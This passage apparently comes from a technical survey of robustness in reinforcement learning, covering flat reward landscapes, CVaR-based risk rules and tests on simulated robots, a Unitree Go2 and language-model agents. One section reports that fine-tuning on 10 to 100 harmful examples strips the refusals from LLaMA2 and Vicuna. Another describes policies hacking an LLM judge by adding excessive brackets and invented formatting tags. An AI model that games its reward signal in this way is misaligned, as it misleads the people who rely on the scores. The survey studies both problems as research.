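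The same arithmetic limits a guarantee that Chen and colleagues give for any fine-tuning, however hostile. If a benchmark score runs from 0 to 1, and the score is averaged over random noise both before and after fine-tuning, then

drop in average score ≤ distance moved / (σ√(2π))

At σ = 0.003, the right-hand side reaches 1 at a distance of about 0.0075, where the guarantee becomes empty. That is about 33,000 times shorter than the typical distance covered by the noise. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose and give a tighter version, but at this noise level it also covers only distances of a few thousandths.

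In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in practice. They added random noise to the parameters of four families of language models and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Each model kept refusing until the noise reached a certain size, and then its refusals suddenly broke down. Peng and colleagues used the term "safety basin" for the region where refusals hold, and scored each model by its average safety across random changes of up to half the size of its parameters.

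They then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Basin score | Before fine-tuning | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Peng and colleagues compared only two models, which is too few to establish their conclusion that the basin score measures the risk of fine-tuning. LLaMA2, which had the higher score, remained safer, but it was already slightly safer before fine-tuning. The difference was also small in practice, since both models lost nearly all their safety after only 10 examples. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept both models inside the basin, so the choice of training data mattered far more than the difference in basin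 scores.

Peng and colleagues note that random directions are almost perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning. Post-update spread avoids this problem by using real updates, but only if later updates resemble the ones tested.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies takes policies with equal mean returns but different post-update spreads, trains them further and checks which ones fail. The 600 checkpoints that Rahn and colleagues collected would suit this test. An experimenter could match them by robot, algorithm, mean return and stage of training, then train each for 10, 1,000 and 100,000 further updates. Matching by stage is necessary because the language-model results show that sensitivity can change during training for reasons that also affect later learning.

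The experimenter would need to continue training each policy several times with different random batches, since a single run could fail by bad luck. A second set of runs would use a changed reward, to separate tolerance of more training from tolerance of a new objective. The experimenter should record the worst return during each run as well as the final one, because an engineer may have to stop at any point. If low spread predicted fewer failures after 10 updates but not after 1,000, it would help an engineer decide when to stop training, but not which policy to train further.

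The language-model results also don't cover reinforcement learning, which Springer and colleagues and Watts and colleagues both leave to future work. Their results come from fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model's own outputs become its training data, so a small early change can alter every later update.

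## Does stability under parameter changes carry over to changed conditions?

Further training changes the policy, whereas most distribution shifts change its environment. Rahn and colleagues suggested that a policy in a quiet neighbourhood might also cope with changes in its environment, but they did not test this. Lee and Yoon (2025) tested the idea on three simulated robots and offered a proof in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They studied flat reward, which means that small changes to a policy's parameters hardly change its return.

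### What the proof covers

Lee and Yoon define a policy as being at an E-flat reward maximum if no parameter change of length up to E alters its expected return, but some longer change lowers it. They call a policy Δ-action robust if no action error of size up to Δ alters its expected return, but some larger error lowers it. An action error is the difference between the action the policy chose and the one the robot carried out, as when a motor turns slightly too far.

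Their Proposition 1 states that a policy at an E-flat maximum is Δ-action robust, where

Δ ≤ ‖J‖ · E + terms of order E²

The Jacobian J describes how the policy's average action responds to its parameters. If ‖J‖ is 2, a parameter change of length 0.01 shifts the average action by at most about 0.02.

As printed, this inequality guarantees nothing useful. An engineer needs a lower bound on the error a policy can tolerate, but the inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.02, which even a policy that tolerates almost no error satisfies.

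The proof in the appendix establishes a weaker result. It assumes that the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. A parameter change then shifts the average action in each state, which has the same effect on the return as an action error of the same size. A flat policy therefore tolerates every action error that a small enough parameter change could produce. Lee and Yoon conclude that it tolerates all errors up to that size, which does not follow.

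Suppose a robot lifts a tray with two arms. The return is 100 if the arms' speeds differ by at most 0.1 cm per second and both are between 1 and 3 cm per second. Otherwise the tray falls and the return is 0. The policy's only parameter is the speed of both arms, set to 2. Any parameter change up to 1 leaves the return at 100, so E is 1. The Jacobian's size is √2, so the formula gives about 1.4 cm per second. But an error of 0.2 cm per second in one arm's speed makes the tray fall. The landscape is flat despite this weakness because every parameter change affects both arms equally.

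A neural network has thousands of parameters and can produce a much wider variety of errors than this policy, so the gap may be small in practice. Some gap remains because a slightly altered network makes nearly the same error in two nearly identical states, whereas random motor noise can push the robot left at one step and right at the next.

The size of J matters too. Lee and Yoon acknowledge that J may be very large in deep networks, and they list common training practices that keep it small. But a small J also makes flatness less informative, because when parameter changes barely alter the actions, a flat landscape is evidence only about very small action errors. The agent on the ledge had this problem when its network strongly favored the step forward.

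Lee and Yoon extend the argument to changed dynamics and changed rewards only in a remark they label informal. Some changes in dynamics resemble action errors. For example, a robot with a heavier body moves somewhat as if its motors were weaker. An icy floor is different because it limits the force between foot and floor whatever action the policy chooses.

### Flatter policies on three robots

To find flat policies, Lee and Yoon trained PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the method that Watts and colleagues used for language models. Each update has four steps:

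1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current parameters. (Here a lower loss means a higher return.)
2. Move the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the second gradient.

The method needs two gradient calculations per update instead of one, and its results are sensitive to the choice of ρ. On the hopper, 0.01 worked best, 0.005 brought little benefit and 0.05 made training unstable.

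Lee and Yoon compared this method with plain PPO and two algorithms designed for robustness, RARL and RNAC. RARL trains the policy against an adversary that disturbs the robot, and RNAC optimises for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics. Lee and Yoon trained each method five times and evaluated the policies over 100 runs. The table gives retention, which is performance under a perturbation divided by performance without it.

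| Robot and change | PPO | RNAC | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, action noise | 31% | 37% | 68% | 76% |
| Hopper, action noise | 46% | 38% | 58% | 61% |
| Walker2d, action noise | 12% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| HalfCheetah, torso 20% heavier | 80% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Hopper, torso 20% heavier | 48% | 53% | 98% | 100% |
| Walker2d, torso 20% heavier | 16% | 17% | 99% | 102% |
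| HalfCheetah, friction 12% lower | 101% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Hopper, friction 12% lower | 51% | 19% | 69% | 78% |
| Walker2d, friction 12% lower | 95% | 87% | 64% | 101% |

SAM had the highest retention in eight of the nine tests. The exception was halfcheetah on a more slippery floor, which hardly affected any method. For the hopper with action noise, the ranking depends on the measure: RARL lost fewer points than SAM (1,174 against 1,454) but kept a smaller share of its score because it started lower.

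The policies trained with SAM were also better before any perturbation, with returns in the action-noise tests that were higher than PPO's by 37% on halfcheetah, 17% on hopper and 5% on walker2d. Retention adjusts for the different starting points, but a better-trained policy may be more robust for reasons unrelated to flatness. Walker2d is therefore the most convincing case, since the unperturbed returns were close and, with the heavier torso, PPO kept 16% of its return while SAM kept all of its return. On halfcheetah, SAM and RARL had almost identical unperturbed returns, 6,562 and 6,561, and their retention with the heavier torso differed by only 3 percentage points.

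If flatness caused the improvement, more flattening should make the policy more robust. SAM reduced the largest curvature of the landscape by a factor of about 55 on halfcheetah, from 15,193 to 276, and retention with the heavier torso rose from 80% to 95%. On the hopper, the curvature fell only from 131 to 81, yet retention rose from 48% to 100%. Three robots are too few to be sure, but SAM may help partly by other means, such as leading PPO to a different gait.

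Robustness to one change also did not ensure robustness to another. In a test on the hopper, SAM kept 98% of its return with a torso 30% heavier but only 44% with friction 24% higher. PPO kept 44% and 18%, respectively.

Some of the additional experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Lee and Yoon repeated the tests with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, but the published TRPO figures for mass and friction are identical to PPO's, so only the action-noise results can count as a second test. In those results, SAM again had the higher retention on all three robots. To test changed rewards, Lee and Yoon added noise to the reward during training and then measured performance under normal conditions. This shows whether training still works with noisy rewards, but not how a trained policy performs under a different reward function.

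Two other tests used simple tasks with discrete actions, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In both, PPO had the same unperturbed score with and without SAM, so these tests avoid the problem of unequal starting points. With noise added to the network's outputs, PPO retained 93% of its score without SAM and 96% with it on the pole task, and 88% and 94% on the spacecraft task. However, noise in a network's outputs is very close to a parameter change, so these results give little evidence about changes in the world.

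### Flatness and rare costly actions

Distance in parameter space is a poor measure of how differently two policies act, so *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) defines the neighbourhood by how much the policy's action probabilities change. It otherwise follows the same steps as SAM, and it worked better than a version based on parameter distance.

SHAPO can also improve the tail by making rare mistakes change the policy more than rare successes do. In a simplified policy that draws actions from a normal distribution, an ordinary update weights each action by its distance from the mean, multiplied by its advantage. With the perturbation size used in the paper's example, SHAPO gives an action three standard deviations from the mean about 30% more weight than the ordinary update does if the action was bad, and about 24% less if it was good.

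Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several safe-learning algorithms. It improved safety, performance or both in two navigation tasks with hazards and two walking tasks where falls count as failures. It also shortened the tail of costs per episode, for example by reducing the 95th percentile on the ant task.

Training for stability under parameter changes also improved the worst outcomes, which connects the two criteria. But these were outcomes during training in an unchanged environment. Mani and colleagues argue that the performance of nearby policies may better reflect performance in the real world, where the dynamics differ from the simulator's, but their experiments do not test this.

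### Language-model agents are more fragile

Developers often compress a language model before deploying it, by pruning parts of the network or quantising it (storing its parameters with fewer bits). *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* tests how agents trained by reinforcement learning withstand such changes. The agents are based on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and work in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

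Removing the least important 20% of channels in the model's feed-forward layers cut success from 57% to 2% on WebShop and from 88% to 42% on ALFWorld.

The paper's examples resemble the sudden missteps of the walking robots. Pruned or otherwise perturbed agents began a task correctly, then made an error from which they did not recover. A quantised shopping agent found the right product and selected the correct colour and size, but then kept clicking the size button until it ran out of steps, and never bought the item. An agent with noise in its channels left out the markers that the household environment requires around each command, so the environment ignored most of its actions.

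The table gives retention on WebShop, averaged over three seeds, for ordinary training and three methods that perturb the model during training. One adds equal noise to all channels, another is a version of SAM, and the third, SPrPO, adds less noise to sensitive channels.

| Change to the trained model | Ordinary training | Equal noise | SAM | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in channels | 33% | 35% | 29% | 50% |
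| 5% of channels dropped at random | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| 20% of channels pruned | 4% | 1% | 1% | 21% |
| 40% of individual weights pruned | 74% | 68% | 57% | 84% |
| Parameters stored in 6 bits | 79% | 79% | 67% | 93% |

Policies trained with SAM kept a smaller share of their performance than ordinarily trained policies in every row, the opposite of SAM's effect on the robots. The results on ALFWorld were mixed. Policies trained with SAM kept less after channel pruning (25% against 48%), but more after weight pruning (59% against 47%) and when each parameter was stored in 4 bits (69% against 55%).

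These results show that a method that makes small robot controllers robust may not work for language models, but not that flat policies are fragile. The paper maps the reward landscape for ordinary training and SPrPO but not for SAM, so SAM may not have found flat regions. The researchers also had to use a very small perturbation because a larger one made training collapse.

### How variance limits the risk of a harmful update

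SPrPO rests on the condition mentioned earlier, that an update's expected improvement must be large compared with how much it varies across perturbations. For an average improvement m with variance v, the inequality behind this condition (Cantelli's) gives

probability that the update makes a perturbed policy worse ≤ v / (v + m²)

If the average improvement is 2 points and its standard deviation is 1, the probability is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is at most about 6%, and with a standard deviation of 6 it is at most 90%, which is a very weak guarantee. To keep the probability below 5%, the average improvement must be at least 4.4 times the standard deviation. This requirement is strict because the inequality allows for any shape of distribution. For a normal distribution, about 1.6 times would be enough.

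SPrPO treats channels differently because the estimated improvement is more sensitive to noise in some channels than in others. If the perturbation is independent normal noise with variance σᵢ² in channel i, the variance of the estimated improvement is at most the sum of σᵢ² · Sᵢ over all channels. The sensitivity Sᵢ is the average squared slope of the estimated improvement in channel i.

If two channels have sensitivities of 100 and 1, equal noise with variance 0.01 in each gives a limit of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. Cutting the noise's standard deviation in the sensitive channel to a tenth of its original value lowers the limit to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. For an average improvement of 1, the bound on the chance of harm then drops from about 50% to about 2%, even though the noise in the less sensitive channel is unchanged.

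In the full theorem, m is a cautious estimate, the measured improvement minus a penalty for how far the update changes the policy. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, the penalty is 1,520 · A · d², where A is the largest possible advantage and d is the largest change in action probabilities in any state. A change of 1% gives a penalty of 0.15 A, and a change of 10% gives 15 A, which is more than any single action could gain. The bound is therefore more useful for showing where noise does harm than as a guarantee for a real training run.

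The guarantee also covers only the assumed perturbations. The researchers assume normally distributed noise because they do not know what a deployed model will face. Pruning removes chosen channels rather than adding this noise, so the theorem does not predict SPrPO's success against pruning, which was found by experiment. The theorem also does not cover a changed shop or an unfamiliar room.

The paper does contain one test of changed conditions. About half of the ALFWorld tasks came from outside the training distribution. Without any perturbation of the network, success rates were as follows:

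| Training method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 86.1% | 3.0 |
| Equal noise | 89.3% | 88.8% | 0.5 |
| SAM | 90.5% | 83.1% | 7.4 |
| SPrPO | 94.1% | 89.6% | 4.5 |

SPrPO withstood most changes to the network best, and it had the highest success rate on unfamiliar tasks. But its success rate dropped slightly more from familiar to unfamiliar tasks than that of ordinary training, so tolerance of parameter changes did not reduce the effect of the shift. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and come from three seeds. The two groups of tasks may also differ in more than familiarity, since after 20% channel pruning all four methods did better on the unfamiliar tasks than on the familiar ones.

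### Flatness and reward hacking

A changed scoring rule is another kind of shift, and it is common in language-model training. Developers often cannot compute the reward they want, so they train on a proxy, such as another model's score. Reward hacking occurs when the policy finds answers that score well on the proxy but are bad by the true standard. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient from the training objective, which steers the policy towards flatter regions.

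They build on the result of Lee and Yoon, but allow the return to fall slightly within the flat region instead of requiring it to stay constant. In their argument, a flat maximum makes it unlikely that two similar answers will receive very different proxy scores. They then assume that the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers. Any steep jump in the proxy must therefore be an error, and

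extra error of the proxy ≥ 2 · (s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P

Here P is the share of answer pairs that are within distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. L is the maximum rate at which the true reward can change, and s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The error measures how badly the proxy predicts which of two answers people would prefer. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the extra error is at least 0.013.

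Steep jumps prove that the proxy is wrong, but their absence does not prove that it is right, because when P is 0 the inequality implies only that the extra error is at least 0. A proxy that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly flat but useless. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima and might then cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this. The first step of the argument also has the same gap as the earlier proof, and it assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete pieces of text.

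The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained models really solved.

| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
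| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the policy learned to exploit the judge by using excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. In the smaller model, the gradient grew as true accuracy collapsed. In a separate experiment on summarising text, the gradient, the sharpness of the landscape and the reward model's error all rose at first, then fell together. This pattern fits the theory, but all three could also reflect how long the model had been training.

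This is a narrower kind of transfer than in the robot experiments. The problems and the form of the answers stayed the same, and only the standard for judging them changed, from a proxy to the standard it was meant to approximate. These results are not evidence that a flat policy would do well if its owner began to reward something else entirely.

### Consistent agents are not always robust agents

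A similar question about rollout spread is whether an agent that gives the same result every time also copes better when conditions change. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists consistency and robustness as separate properties. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

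They ran each task five times under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, consistency is an inverse measure of rollout spread. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Robustness is retention capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under changed conditions.

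Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, altered the names and formats of the data the agent received, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. They used 165 general research and reasoning tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

Robustness generally rose with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways and vary between them. Choosing the most consistent agent could therefore mean choosing a less robust one.

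The study does not measure how well one score predicts the other for individual models. Most models also scored close to the maximum for tool failures and altered formats, so there were few differences to predict. Rewording separated the models more clearly, but it is a mild shift, much smaller than a customer making a new kind of request.

### Which transfers have support

The evidence that stability carries over is strongest for small policies in simulated robots, where policies with flat reward, meaning reward that changes little when the parameters change, coped better with action noise and a heavier body. The evidence on friction is more mixed. In language models, steering training towards flatter regions also helped when the true standard differed from the proxy. All of this support is experimental, because the proofs do not establish the conclusions that Lee and Yoon, and Ackermann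 and colleagues, draw from them.

Flat policies are still only assumed to protect against unfamiliar tasks, and the ALFWorld results give that assumption little support. None of these experiments tested them on blurred images, delayed signals or obstacles in new places.

These experiments, like the work on sharpness-aware pretraining, compare training methods, so they do not show that post-update spread can identify the more robust of two finished policies. An experimenter could easily check this on matched checkpoints like those proposed for the test of further training, by making the robot's torso 20% heavier and running each policy again.

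## How much average return to give up for a better tail

Most arguments for low spread or a good tail are about policies with equal mean returns. Real candidates rarely have equal means, so choosing between them requires deciding how much average return to give up for a better tail. There are several rules for deciding this, and they can lead to different choices from the same test results.

### Six rules applied to three policies

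Policy A returns 100 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, B returns 80 nine times in ten and 180 otherwise, and C always returns 30.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 60 | 60 | 30 | A or B |
| Mean minus 3 standard deviations | 0 | 0 | 30 | C |
| Highest mean, if CVaR at α = 0.1 is at least 50 | CVaR 0 | CVaR 80 | CVaR 30 | B |
| Gain over an existing policy worth 20, divided by standard deviation | 2.3 | 2.3 | infinite | C |
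| Chance that five runs all return at least 50 | 59% | 100% | 0% | B |
| Highest mean, ties broken by lowest LTP | 90, LTP 0.1 | 90, LTP 0 | 30, LTP 0 | B |

The first two rows use the score μ − λσ, which penalizes spread. A and B both score 90 − 30λ and C scores 30, so C wins once λ exceeds 2, although it has the lowest mean. Choosing C over B is hard to defend, because B's worst return is 80 and C never returns more than 30. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) allows only risk measures that never prefer a policy whose returns are always lower. CVaR meets this condition, but μ − λσ does not.

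The score μ − λσ equals the lowest possible CVaR at α = 1/(1 + λ²) for a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so λ = 2 corresponds to α = 0.2 and λ = 3 to α = 0.1. A spread penalty therefore assumes the worst about the shape of the distribution. At λ = 3, this assumption is correct for A but far too pessimistic for B. A tester who has recorded the returns can avoid it by calculating CVaR directly.

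A penalty can also favour the policy with the worse tail. The skewness penalty that Jabs and colleagues tested uses signed skewness, so it would reward A for its rare failures and penalise B for its rare windfalls. Their kurtosis penalty would not distinguish them, because both have a kurtosis of about 8.1.

With a CVaR floor, the tester sets a minimum CVaR and chooses the policy with the highest mean return among those that meet it. The floor does not limit how much mean return the tester might give up. If only A and C were available, a tester with a floor of 20 at α = 0.1 would choose C and give up 60 points of mean return. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the test runs and reporting each metric separately instead of combining them into one score. Setting the floor in advance prevents the tester from adjusting it later to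 suit a preferred policy.

Dividing the gain by the spread has a different weakness. C improves on the existing policy by only 10 points, but its spread is zero, so its ratio is infinite.

Another approach is to require repeated success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports the share of tasks that an agent completes in every repeated run. An agent that always fails scores zero on this measure but gets the highest score on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure. The result depends on what return counts as success. If 20 is enough, C succeeds every time. If success requires 90, A has a 59% chance of five successes in a row and B has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

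Rahn and colleagues use spread or LTP only to choose between policies with a given level of return. Choosing by LTP alone would favor poor policies, because the threshold is half of the policy's own usual return. Suppose a policy returns 100 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise. Its threshold is 50, so its LTP is 0.1. If its usual return drops to 70, the threshold drops to 35 and the LTP improves to 0, even though no return has increased.

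Exact ties are rare, so the tester must decide which means are close enough to count as equal. If A's mean were 91, a strict tie-breaker would select A, while a tolerance of 2 points would let B win on LTP. The tolerance limits how much average return the tester can give up, which neither a floor nor a spread penalty does.

### What a spread penalty can cost

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose a spread penalty for comparing finished policies. They define policy reproducibility as the ability of a policy to perform similarly each time it runs. In their example, one robot cooks the best breakfast ever on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, about once a week. Another always cooks a decent breakfast and has the same mean return. They expect most users to prefer the second robot, and they score policies with a lower confidence bound:

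score = mean return − λ × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the returns from their median. Flageat and colleagues chose it because a few unusual rollouts hardly affect it, but that also means it can fail to reflect the failures that the score is meant to penalize. If the first robot's good breakfasts are all equally good, its MAD is zero however bad the burnt ones are. MAD is also zero for A, B and C, so A's failures would not lower its score at any λ. The interquartile range, which Flageat and colleagues suggest as an alternative, would not reflect the burnt breakfasts either.

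The score was tested on policies for the simulated ant and halfcheetah, with each policy run 256 times under several kinds of noise. On the ant, SAC had a higher average return than evolution strategies, which trains a network using noisy copies of it, but SAC's returns varied more.

| Noise on the ant | Mean, SAC | Mean, evolution strategies | MAD, SAC | MAD, evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
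| Starting state | 7,269 | 5,306 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Actions | 6,752 | 4,349 | 119.2 | 0.9 |

With noise in the starting state, evolution strategies rank first only if one point of MAD is worth about 1,400 points of mean return. Flageat and colleagues show the ranking reversing at λ = 2,000, where a user would give up 27% of the average return to remove a typical deviation of less than 2 points. Few applications could justify that. With noise in the actions, evolution strategies rank first if one point of MAD is worth only about 20 points of mean return. Before using the score, a tester should therefore work out how much mean return they would give up per point of MAD at their chosen λ.

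If every policy has the same spread, as when a faulty sensor adds the same random error to every policy's reward, the penalty lowers all scores equally and the trade-off disappears. These experiments used the same noise in training and testing, so they show how much favoring reproducibility lowers average return, but not whether it protects against a shift.

### Risk in a shortlist of policies

A company that already runs one policy may want to try several new ones. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well the new policies would perform from records of the existing one. The company can then put the k policies with the highest estimates through a live trial. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, rate the estimation method by the shortlist it produces:

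SharpeRatio@k = (best value in the shortlist − value of the existing policy) / standard deviation of values in the shortlist

The formula adapts the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's gain by its volatility. In place of volatility, it uses the standard deviation of true mean returns across the shortlisted policies, so it does not measure how much a single policy's returns vary. If the shortlist is A and B, the standard deviation is zero because both average 90, and A's failures do not affect it.

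In one example, two estimation methods score identically on three common measures of accuracy, although one underestimates some good policies and the other overestimates some bad ones. The shortlists they produce offer the same improvement over the existing policy, but the second method also sends worse policies to the live trial, and SharpeRatio@k correctly rates it lower.

The second example compares a cautious estimation method with random selection. The cautious method has the higher SharpeRatio@k when the existing policy is worth 5, the two are about equal at 10, and random selection has the higher ratio at 15. Random selection therefore scores better when the existing policy is good, even though customers then lose most from a bad replacement. This happens because the denominator measures how much the candidates differ from each other rather than how far they fall below the existing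 policy.

Kiyohara and colleagues then compared five estimation methods on seven tasks, with ten trials per task. The method that scored best on SharpeRatio@5 differed from the one that scored best on rank correlation, which measures how well a method orders the policies, in 36 of the 70 trials. It differed from the best method by squared error in 42 trials, and from the best by regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong policy, in 59. These differences show that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure leads to better decisions.

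### A walking robot with different levels of caution

Zeng and Dixit tested caution under changed conditions more directly. They trained policies for a four-legged robot to follow speed commands on flat simulated ground, maximising mean return while keeping CVaR above a floor. They did not maximise CVaR, because methods that do put little weight on good rollouts and so learn less from them.

The floor moved during training:

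new floor = 0.3 × current α-quantile of returns + 0.7 × old floor

The α-quantile is never lower than CVaR at the same α, so this schedule keeps pushing for better tail returns as the policy improves. However, the engineer never sets a minimum acceptable return, and the finished policy is not guaranteed to meet one. In the training environment, the method with a moderately cautious α = 0.25 learned more slowly than PPO but ended with a comparable mean return.

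Zeng and Dixit then compared five risk levels (0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) with ordinary PPO in eight simulated settings not used in training. They trained ten policies at each level and ran each policy in 1,000 parallel simulations.

| Change from training | Result |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in speed readings | α = 0.05 nearly doubled PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Joint commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | α = 0.05 nearly doubled PPO's mean and CVaR |
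| Rough ground, up to 10 cm difference in height | Smaller α gave a better mean and tail |
| A push every 5 seconds | Smaller α gave a better mean and tail |
| Varied friction | α = 0.25 performed best |
| Old observations randomly replacing new ones | α = 0.25 performed best |
| Wider range of joint gains | PPO performed best |
| Slope of 20 degrees | PPO performed best |

In the first four settings, greater caution improved both the mean and the tail, so there was no trade-off. Zeng and Dixit say PPO led in the last two because those were closest to training. That explanation is doubtful, since all training took place on flat ground and the range of joint gains (how strongly the joints respond to commands) was eight times as wide in the test. An engineer could not easily have used this explanation to predict which changes would favour PPO.

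They also tested three of the policies on a real robot, a Unitree Go2. It walked on flat ground, crossed a ramp, and walked on artificial grass covering soft cones 11 cm high. On the grass, a trial succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds.

| Surface | Policy | Success | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 |
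| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 |
| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 |

The average reward given up for a better tail depended on the surface. On flat ground, the α = 0.05 policy earned 22% less reward than PPO and was no more successful. On grass, it earned 7% less, but its success rate was 30 percentage points higher. The α = 0.25 policy earned only 3% less than PPO on flat ground and more than PPO on the other two surfaces.

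The α = 0.05 policy took short steps and was sometimes too cautious to make progress. When Zeng and Dixit commanded full speed, it failed to advance up the ramp, and it stopped on the grass when a cone trapped the robot's foot. The α = 0.25 policy took longer steps and could step over the cones. The PPO policy moved faster but lost its balance more often, especially on the way down the ramp.

Zeng and Dixit report running 15 hardware trials for each policy on each surface, but 15 trials cannot produce success rates of 30%, 55%, 70% or 85%. All the rates would fit 20 trials. With either number, the gap between 55% and 70% on the ramp could easily be due to chance. They also write that PPO had the highest reward rate on grass, but in their table α = 0.25 has the highest.

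### Choosing the risk level during deployment

Since no risk level was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose between the three policies as it walked. They used a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, which repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The robot runs one policy for a short episode and records the return. The algorithm then calculates an upper bound for each policy and selects the policy with the highest:

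upper bound = m + √(2vL/n) + 3RL/n

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, n is the number of times the robot has tried it, and R is the range of possible returns. L grows slowly with the number of episodes. A policy that the robot has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The algorithm needs no measurements of the terrain.

In seven trials on each surface, the algorithm settled on PPO for flat ground and α = 0.25 for the ramp, both within about two minutes. On grass, it dropped the α = 0.05 policy because it earned less reward per second, even though it had the highest success rate (85%, against 60% and 55% for the other two). The algorithm divided its choices almost equally between the remaining policies.

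The algorithm searches for the highest mean reward, so it discards a safer policy whenever that policy has a lower mean reward. The variance term even favours erratic policies by raising their upper bounds, whereas a lower confidence bound would reduce their scores. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the algorithm does not account for the risk of failure or favour safer policies that earn less. They also note that it assumes stable average returns, which may not hold if the terrain keeps changing.

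Learning by trial also puts a real robot at risk of falling. After 1,250 time steps on the ramp, the algorithm was still choosing PPO with a probability of 0.54, although PPO completed only 30% of its ramp trials. Requiring a success rate of at least 80% could correct the final choice on grass, where only the α = 0.05 policy would qualify, but it would rule out all three policies on the ramp. The robot would still have to risk falls to find out which policies met the requirement.

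### Caution about outcomes and caution about the model

CVaR can guard against bad luck in a known environment or against a mistaken model of the environment. Han and colleagues treat the two separately, applying an inner risk measure to the outcomes under one set of dynamics and an outer measure to the range of dynamics that are plausible given the data.

Suppose policy A fails in either 5% or 15% of rollouts, and the tester considers both rates equally likely. A's mean return is 95 or 85. If the tester is cautious only about the model, using an outer CVaR at α = 0.5, A scores 85. If the tester is cautious only about outcomes, using an inner CVaR at α = 0.1, A scores 50 under the lower failure rate and 0 under the higher one, which average 25.

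Han and colleagues tested their method on two small problems, ordering stock when demand is uncertain and betting on coin tosses. In the betting problem, an agent sees how many of 10 coins landed heads and can bet on whether the next toss will produce more or fewer heads. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6 in training. An agent that maximises its mean return abstains only after six heads, while one with an inner CVaR at α = 0.5 abstains after five, six or seven.

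They then changed the coins' probability of heads to values between 0.3 and 0.9, changed the demand pattern, and recorded the worst result across the changed conditions. In both problems, the worst result was better with an outer CVaR than with an outer mean. However, they tested each inner measure separately, so the results support caution about the model but do not show whether caution about outcomes protects against a shift.

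The protection may also fade with more training. Han and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the true dynamics of the training environment. Once little uncertainty remains, the outer CVaR is almost the same as the outer mean, even though deployment may differ from training as much as before. Han and colleagues report that their method's robustness advantage was clearest early in training, and they suggest that stopping early might help.

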